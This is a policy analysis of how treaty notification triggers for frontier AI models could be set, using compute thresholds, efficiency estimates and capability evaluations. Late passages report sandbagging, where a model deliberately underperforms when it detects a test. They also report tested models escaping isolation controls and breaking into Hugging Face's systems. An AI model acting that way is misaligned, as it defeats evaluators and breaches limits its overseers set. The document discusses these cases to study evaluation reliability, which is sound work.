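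To divide the training compute among models of different sizes, they used the pattern in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took about 90% of it. The largest run's own share had varied a great deal from year to year, so they let it range from 5% to 50%. A small share means that many developers can afford runs of nearly the same size, which raises the count. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and obtained these cumulative totals:

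| Models above | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The first number in each cell is the median, and the range in brackets contains 90% of the results. Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would be caught by a relative threshold that covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. Their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35.

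Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 through 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range, but they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which weakens this evidence. They think their medians are more likely to be too low than too high, because Epoch AI's database of notable models leaves out many smaller ones. On the other hand, they count models that neither the EU nor the United States would regulate, such as those available only in China. Those models would belong in the count for a treaty that included China.

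Epoch AI similarly forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its more cautious and more aggressive scenarios give about 10 and 80 for 2027. The agreement between the two forecasts is only weak evidence that they are right, because both extrapolate from the same database.

Erben and colleagues also used Epoch AI's data to predict how many models would pass 10^25 by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across those dates, their confidence intervals run from 25 to 2,007 models. A regulator could not plan its staffing around a range that wide. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months, which fits Kumar and Manning's figures much better than the top of that range.

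Public information about the largest training runs is also becoming scarcer. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. It may be that nobody trained a model that large, or that someone did and published too little for outsiders to estimate its compute. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that developers often keep the exact figure secret. If outside counts are falling behind, a duty to notify would give governments information they cannot get from public sources.

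### Whether the EU should raise its number

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26. They think compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 catches too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. A regulator can examine only a limited number of models thoroughly, so time spent on old models leaves less for new ones. They also worry that a low threshold would discourage research institutes and small developers. They think the EU can accept missing a few models because the Commission can still designate a dangerous one below the threshold.

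Kumar and Manning's figures suggest that 10^26 would meet this target, but only briefly. Subtracting each year's median total from the next year's gives about 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026 and 34 in 2028. The total above 10^26 at the end of 2028 would be about the same as the total above 10^25 at the end of 2026, so raising the threshold tenfold would delay reaching that total by about two years.

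France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi reported in 2025. The French developer Mistral would clearly benefit. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25, both above the present threshold and far below 10^26. But people who worry about AI risk have called for a revision too, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also wanted companies to be able to rebut the presumption.

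There is a reasonable case for keeping 10^25. Erben and colleagues themselves say that the right number depends on the aim, and 10^25 may suit a regulator that wants to cover more than the very top models. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would also exempt increasingly capable models as training methods improve. Developers can already contest the presumption, so catching a harmless model by mistake does less harm. Bertuzzi also raises legal predictability, since companies plan around the number in the law.

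Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it, but cheaper computation brings more developers over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is a short list.

### What the choice means for states receiving notices

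The argument about regulators' capacity is strongest if every notice leads to an evaluation. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026, nearly one for each member of the unit, and evaluating them all thoroughly would be a heavy load.

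A government that only received notices under a treaty would have much less to do. Even the 48 or so new models implied for 2028 would mean about one notice a week, which a small office could read. The load would grow if notices came with technical files, if recipients had a fixed period to raise questions, or if developers had to give notice of every version. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and it leaves out models that are not public.

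Falling costs could still make a 10^25 threshold produce too many notifications. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, by late 2025, the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month, each using about twice the EU's threshold. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Developers will probably use most of that capacity for fewer, larger runs, but models of GPT-4's size will become cheap enough to train for minor purposes, and notifications about them could make the important ones harder to spot.

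A high threshold misses some capable models. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B were close to the frontier when they came out, but both were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Differences in compute among the largest models are also a poor guide to differences in ability. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that Grok 4 had more pre-training than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably trained Claude Opus 4 with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so outsiders can't be sure whether it exceeds 10^26.

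The threshold also determines which countries have anything to declare. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list includes models above 10^25 from American companies, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. Both models above 10^26 were American. At that time, a treaty set at 10^26 would have obliged the United States to notify China while China, as far as outsiders could tell, had nothing to report. At 10^25, both governments would have had to give notice from the start. Chinese developers may have crossed 10^26 since, and American negotiators would want to know whether they had before agreeing to that threshold.

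## How a fixed compute number ages

Any compute threshold that states choose will start to go out of date as soon as they sign. Developers keep using more computation for their largest runs, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Better methods also reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability, so a model trained with less than the threshold can eventually be dangerous.

### How fast the largest runs are growing

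In November, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still reported that training compute was growing fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest training run grows tenfold in about 17 months. If negotiators set a threshold at the training compute of the best current models, the best new models could use ten times that much before the treaty entered into force.

The current pace may be slower, since fivefold is an average going back to 2020. In a February post in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho (2026) observed that AI had become more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Chip sales also suggest a slowdown. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

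Developers can increase training compute faster than the chip supply grows for a while, by giving one run a larger share of their chips or by training for longer. But Epoch AI's *Longest training run* projects that training times will reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If the largest runs grew only as fast as chip sales, a tenfold increase would take about two and a half years, which is still fast by the standards of a treaty.

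### The same ability for less compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Let g be the factor by which it improves each year, and let T0 be a threshold just low enough to catch every model that has some dangerous ability today. After t years, the threshold that would still catch that ability is:

T(t) = T0 ÷ g^t

Suppose the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after three years the threshold has to be 27 times lower, at about 3.7 × 10^24. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it has to be 1,000 times lower, at 10^23. The rates in this table all come from published estimates:

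| Yearly gain (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

Clark's 2024 estimate puts the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $104 million, so a run of 10^23 would have cost about $100,000. If the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold each year, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^23 after three years. Epoch AI finds that a dollar also buys about 49% more chip performance each year, which would lower the cost of the smaller run to roughly $30,000 over the same period. A university research group could then afford an ability that once required one of the world's richest companies.

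The formula gives the fastest rate at which the threshold might need to fall. Heim and Koessler note that the same ability can become less dangerous as society adapts, for instance if defenders learn to use AI to find and fix software flaws first. The threshold could then fall more slowly, or even rise. The ability could also become more dangerous if more people wanted to misuse the models.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

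The best-known estimate of g comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a statistical model relating performance to each model's size, training data and date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is about 2.7-fold a year, which most people round to three. The 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. The study left out post-training, and its data end before reasoning models appeared.

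*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and a different group, first combined many test results into a single capability score for each model. It then assumed that:

score = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The researchers estimated k from models of different sizes within the same family, then used it to work out b for all the other models. They found that k was 0.168 and that b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, so a year of better methods raised the score as much as multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about six. Their estimates of this multiplier ranged from 1-fold to 50-fold, depending mainly on which models they used to find k.

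The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher is also one of the researchers behind the draft agreement with thresholds at 10^22 and 10^24. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten tests, then measured how fast the lowest training compute used to reach each score level fell. The weighted average across levels was a 57-fold reduction a year, and the median was 16-fold.

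These results are very noisy, with rates at individual score levels ranging from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. One critic argued that two models known for using compute wastefully, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the average. Scher reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44-fold, with the median still at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. Scher's overall estimate is about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. The critic declined to bet against Scher but forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year, which is fairly close to Scher's estimate.

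The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model did better on tests with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year. But Scher chose both models partly because they were unusually efficient for their time. In a slower example from Ho, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used the same training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but does far better on a test of general knowledge, which implies an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.

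Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher distinguishes progress at the frontier, where better methods produce abilities no model has had before, from catch-up, where developers reach an existing ability with less compute. Catch-up is often faster because developers can train new models on the outputs of old ones and already know that the ability is achievable. Catch-up is also the better measure for a notification threshold, since governments want to know how soon a small training run could produce an ability that first appeared in a huge one. But 60-fold is probably too high. Newer models may have had more training aimed at the tests, and Scher scored reasoning models at their highest effort, which replaces some training compute with computation at the time of use.

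Ho reviewed these studies and arrived at a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Later work has not narrowed the range much. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses an estimate equivalent to about 6-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold, and Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold.

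### Gains that depend on scale

Some researchers think the formula may be wrong, because a better method can help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and others, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. Ho reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Most of the total gain came from the switch to the Transformer, and most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data.

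If this pattern holds, much of the measured progress came from using a few good methods in ever larger runs. A small run would benefit less, and a dangerous ability might not appear as far below the threshold as the formula predicts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which abilities eventually stop improving if developers stop adding compute. In newer work, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at only about 1.6-fold a year when model size and data stay the same.

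The evidence for this is still thin. *On the Origin* ran experiments only up to 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated from there to 10^23. Ho also thinks better training data explains much of the recent progress, and Gundlach's figure of 1.6 excludes data improvements by design. Better data could help small runs as well as large ones.

Negotiators could not settle on a value of g from this evidence, and the effect of small differences in g compounds quickly. After three years, the threshold implied by a threefold annual gain is 37 times higher than that implied by a tenfold gain, and 8,000 times higher than that implied by a 60-fold gain.

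### Ability that adds little to the count

Developers can also make a model more capable with very little extra training compute. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so they use more inference compute, the computation needed to run a trained model. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Other things changed too, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

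Ho cites a 2025 estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on difficult science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements after pre-training. On those tests, the first reasoning models would have used up the whole margin within months. Counting post-training compute towards the threshold would restore little of it.

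Users can also add inference compute, by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as those above it. Without further research, though, a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 if given extra inference compute, but offers these figures only as an illustration.

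The cost of running a model may not deter an attacker. Scher cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattack code for about $24 per success. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reported in November 2026 that the industry's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Ansari finds that existing compute thresholds do not cover inference. Adding it would be difficult because the total would depend on how people used the model, which a government giving notice before training could not know. One customer might ask the model a single question while another ran it for a month on the same task. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might require large computing clusters, which governments could monitor directly. This monitoring would be a separate duty from giving notice of a training run.

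### Hooker's objection and the reply

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) is the best-known case against compute thresholds. Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so any fixed number is likely to fail. If the number is too low, regulators have to examine too many models, and if it is too high, it catches almost nothing. Researchers are also poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can know where to put the threshold. Hooker notes that neither the EU nor the United States justified the number it chose.

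As evidence, Hooker lists small models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model. This is good evidence that size does not guarantee ability, but weaker evidence about compute, because compute also depends on the amount of training data, and a small model may have trained on far more text. Hooker's evidence also compares the best small models with mediocre large ones, while a threshold is meant to find the best large ones.

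Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary for policymakers, adds that a model's risk depends on where people use it. It also warns that developers can improve a model without adding to the compute counted toward a threshold. Cohere has an interest in the matter because it builds models and would have to comply with such rules, but later developments, including reasoning models, have largely supported this warning.

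Defenders of thresholds reply that compute only has to work as a first filter, not as a measure of danger, and that it does this by showing regulators which models are at the frontier, where new dangers will probably appear first. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but says that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

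This reply works better for notification than for heavier duties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a crude threshold is acceptable for a duty such as registration, because the worst result of catching the wrong company is extra paperwork. The same is true of an unnecessary notice between governments. An early notice about the first model with a dangerous ability would be useful even if later models fell below the threshold, because other governments could start preparing before the ability spread. They might not have long to prepare. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best model with published weights was only six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber ability.

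A fixed number would still become outdated. A threshold meant to identify the frontier has to rise as the largest runs grow, while one meant to catch a particular ability has to fall as methods improve. If both started at 10^26 FLOP and the largest runs grew fivefold a year, the first would reach 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. Even if methods became only three times as efficient each year, the second would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 over the same period. The two would then differ by a factor of more than 200, so no single number could serve both purposes. States that disagreed about the threshold's purpose would also disagree about every update.

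### Reviewing the number

The simplest fix is to review the threshold regularly. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators do so at least every couple of months, but states tend to work much more slowly. They were supposed to update the Vienna Document every five years. On that schedule, a compute threshold meant to catch a given ability would be 243 times too high by the end of each period if the yearly gain were threefold, and 100,000 times too high if it were tenfold.

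States would have to agree on how often to review the number, who collects the evidence, what majority can change it, and what happens if they cannot agree. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that even the EU's AI Act, which requires updates, has no automatic formula for them. If every change needed consensus, as in the OSCE, a single government could keep an old number that suited its developers. Companies would also have influence, because they hold most of the data on compute and methods that reviewers would need.

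An automatic change would make stalling less attractive. The treaty could, for instance, cut the threshold to a third of its value every year unless a majority voted otherwise, so a government wanting to keep the old number would have to win a vote. But a falling threshold would soon reach ordinary research models, and states would probably have to set a floor below which nobody had to give notice.

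### Following the largest run

The threshold could instead move automatically. Heim and Koessler suggest tying it to the training compute of the model that has used the most so far, or setting it at one-tenth of that amount. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold of this kind would keep the number of notices manageable. It would not address dangerous abilities in smaller models, since it would rise even as those models improved.

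States would have to agree on which run was the largest and whether an unreleased model could count. They would also need to fix the threshold for a set period, such as a year, so that a developer planning a run would know whether it had to give notice.

The country with the largest run could manipulate a threshold set at a tenth of the maximum. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If an American company had secretly completed a run of 2.5 × 10^27, the correct threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26. By keeping that run secret, the United States would oblige China to give notice of a run of 10^26 that the correct threshold would have exempted. A government that wanted fewer notices could exaggerate its largest run. A single wasteful run would also raise the threshold for everyone.

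Hooker prefers a threshold based on a percentile of the models released in a given year, using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Cohere's version would cover models that score in the top percentiles on regularly updated tests. This avoids relying on one run, but a test score is available only after training, so governments would lose the early notice that makes compute attractive. States would also have to agree on which models to compare. A developer could change the percentile by releasing many weak models, or avoid a high score by training its model to do badly on the chosen tests.

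### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If methods have become ten times more efficient since then, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26 FLOP. In theory, a fixed threshold in effective compute would therefore keep corresponding to the same level of ability.

Heim and Koessler find the idea promising but advise regulators not to use it yet. Researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use, or whether to test a model before or after post-training. How well a model predicts text is a fairly stable measure but a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. A test of dangerous skills has all the difficulties of a capability threshold, including developers who make their models underperform. Ho adds that the concept works less well for distilled models, which also draw on their teachers' compute.

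States could avoid testing each model by agreeing on one value of g for all developers. A developer could then calculate its effective compute before training, but this would be equivalent to the falling threshold in the formula above, and states would have the same dispute over the rate. A government whose companies had unusually efficient methods would benefit from a low value of g, because those companies' training runs would count for less than they should.

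Measuring each developer's efficiency separately would be fairer but much harder to negotiate. Heim and Koessler warn that publishing such figures could expose a company's algorithmic progress and intensify competition. The problem would be worse between rival states. A notice of training compute shows how large a run was. A notice of effective compute would also show how good the developer's methods were, and checking it might require access to those methods.

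## Capability as the trigger: when an evaluation result obliges a state to speak

Governments care about training compute only because it gives some idea of what a model can do. They could instead base the trigger on capability. States would agree on a capability threshold, evaluators would test each new frontier model against it, and a state would notify the others when a model in its territory crossed it. Better training methods would not make this threshold out of date, and it would apply to small models as well as large ones. The European Commission can already designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, but no treaty obliges a state to tell others about a test result. Capability is much harder to measure than compute, and two competent teams can test the same model and reach different conclusions.

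### Proposals that leave the threshold open

In September 2026, a group of national leaders asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists signatories from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21 and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

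The signatories did not specify which capabilities they meant, what level of each would count or which test would measure it. They also did not decide who would tell the institution that a threshold had been crossed, and it could hardly convene anyone before being told. They did call for mandatory testing before deployment, which would at least produce results to report.

Scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, had made a related proposal three years earlier at a meeting near Oxford. Their statement, published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) by CHAI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended mandatory registration for creating, selling or using models above "a certain capability threshold", including open-source copies and derivatives. Companies would register with their own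 governments under domestic law. The scientists did not specify the threshold.

A developer cannot test a model before creating it, but the scientists wanted developers to give the authorities predictions of how their systems would behave in outside evaluations. A government could pass on such a prediction early. The two versions of the statement also differ slightly, as the English one covers models and the Chinese one covers AI systems. This could matter a good deal in a treaty, because a system can include tools and other software that make the same model more capable.

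OpenAI's leaders have since proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). They addressed other developers and did not propose a duty between states. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they would judge when a model reaches a threshold partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, but they left the exact threshold open.

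### From an ability to a notice

Several steps lie between a model gaining a capability and a state giving notice of it, and two countries could differ at each one. The first is to define the threshold in words. A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

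Testers then have to choose tasks that stand in for this ability. They cannot let a model attack real banks and hospitals, so they use copies of real software or simulated networks, and have to judge how well the results apply to a target that people are defending.

The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Testers may turn off the safeguards that make a model refuse requests, give it suitable tools and let it try many times. The number of tries alone can decide the result. If a model has a 10% chance of succeeding at a task on each independent try, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 96% chance in thirty. Whether the model can do the task therefore depends on how many tries an attacker would have.

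Testers should leave a margin for error when they compare a result with the threshold. Suppose two states agreed to give notice of any model able to solve 80% of a certain kind of task, and tested each model on 100 examples. A model exactly at the threshold could easily score 76% or 84% by chance. If the states required notice whenever the upper end of the 95% confidence interval reached 80%, a score of 72% would be enough to require it.

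Finally, someone has to interpret the results and report them. Anthropic's safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives the final decision to the chief executive and one other senior official. Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analysed. This promise is close to a capability trigger, but it is voluntary and gives no government a right to be told.

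### Acting before the answer is clear

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical threshold. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on the model, restricted its network access and planned further tests with government agencies. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 1 September, concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

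If a treaty had required notice of a confirmed crossing rather than a possible one, the notice would have come 25 days later. In practice, other governments could read about the August finding the same day in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic had faced the same uncertainty in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that month allowed it to keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make, for example, biological weapons, so it adopted stricter safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed that threshold. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic made a similar decision about the later model Mythos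 5. It found that the model met the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and added protections against both.

A notification trigger could work the same way, so that a state gives notice unless the developer can show that the model is well below the threshold. Without such a rule, as gentic.news points out, measurement problems bias the verdict towards "not crossed". The site suggests adding intermediate warning levels. These would suit notification well, because giving notice is far less burdensome than the safeguards Anthropic adopted.

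Developers may eventually be unable to rule out any capability because their tests have become too easy. Every new frontier model would then require notice, whatever its abilities, and the trigger would work much like a compute threshold set near the frontier.

### How far company definitions differ

States looking for a ready-made threshold would probably start with those that AI companies already use. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, covers the published safety policies of 12 companies, nine of which set capability thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. These laws have not produced a common threshold. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both let each developer choose its own. SB 53 requires large developers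 to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the code asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

The table compares some of the thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's date from July 2026, and the others from METR's comparison of December 2025.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model can do | Compared with |
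|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Replace a scarce, world-leading specialist | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Give meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
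| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole engineering process without people | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Add to the expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology | Enable them to develop a weapon | Not stated |

The comparison in the last column can affect whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's High threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, so a model could cross it even if it offered nothing beyond what other AI models already provide. Google DeepMind's threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI's does not.

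Words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" are not defined by numbers, so two biologists could watch the same novice use the same model and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible, while xAI and the smaller developer Magic rely more on test scores. Scores would be easier for two governments to compare, but a high score on a written test may be weak evidence of whether a novice could succeed in a laboratory.

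In cybersecurity, the companies do not agree on whether to have a threshold. Anthropic's current list has none for cyberattacks, although METR found that the company's May 2025 policy covered cyber operations. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd to leave cyber risks out of the main threat models, even if they are less catastrophic on their own. If the United States relied on its companies' own thresholds, it would have to give notice of a model with Astra's abilities if OpenAI built it, but not if Anthropic did.

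Many companies also worry about AI that automates AI research, since this could bring other dangerous abilities sooner. METR describes the usual concern as automation at the level of a human expert. Anthropic's threshold is much higher. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost.

Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress ran at twice its previous rate and automation was a plausible cause. If compute and better methods together normally gave a ninefold gain each year, doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. Testing a model cannot establish this, because it doesn't show how fast the company was progressing before or why it sped up. Another government would have to get that information from the company.

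Even one company's definitions can change quickly. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote two thresholds, in one case replacing "significantly help" with "functionally substitute". The new wording gives testers a more specific question, but thezvi objects that it covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, not other ways the model might make novel weapons easier to develop.

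### Why a test can give the wrong answer

Evaluations can make a model look weaker than it is, for example when testers have too little time, poor tools or a version of the model that still refuses dangerous requests. METR found that only seven of the 12 companies commit to eliciting a model's full ability. Eliciting it can also be dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models the company was testing with reduced safeguards got past its isolation controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A treaty that required thorough elicitation would also need rules on secure testing.

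Tests also become saturated, meaning the best models score close to the maximum. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A perfect score does not show how much harder a task the model could have managed. Constantin writes that Anthropic's clearest tests are saturated too. An easy test can still show that a weak model is below a threshold, but developers have to rely more on expert judgement for the strongest models, and another country would find that judgement harder to reproduce. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

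A model may also behave differently when it can detect a test, for example by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may have stronger covert abilities, and detect tests more often, than the company believes. Testers can check for sandbagging by training the model briefly on similar tasks, since a sudden jump in its score would suggest the ability was already there. But this check is not conclusive, and the problem is likely to be worst in the most capable models, which matter most for notification.

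Developers can also deliberately change a model's abilities in ways that its training compute does not reflect. Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. A compute trigger would treat the filtered and unfiltered versions the same, while a capability threshold of 85% on that test would catch only the unfiltered one.

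If the ability has really gone, this is an advantage of testing. But Moonshot published the weights on 4 November (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026), so others can try to train the ability back in. A state's testers would have to try this themselves before the state treated a model with public weights as below the threshold.

Some evidence appears only after release, when far more people use a model than tested it. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. But METR relied partly on its own evaluations and on the absence of public reports of such automation since the release. It would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The later evidence was reassuring in this case, but a treaty would also have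 to require notice whenever a developer or government discovers that a model already in use has crossed the capability threshold.

A developer that runs its own tests may prefer a result that lets it carry on, and it may also control the outside review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but another government would have to trust every developer to do the same.

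Companies may also have reasons to exaggerate, since announcing that a model has reached a critical level can impress customers and investors. A government might hide a model that its intelligence services wanted to use, or overstate a model's abilities to deter a rival.

### How errors affect the notices

Suppose states test 20 new models in a year and four of them truly cross the threshold. On average, a test that catches 80% of such models would produce 3.2 correct notices and 0.8 misses. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 16 models, it would produce 1.6 false notices. Recipients would then get 4.8 notices, a third of them false.

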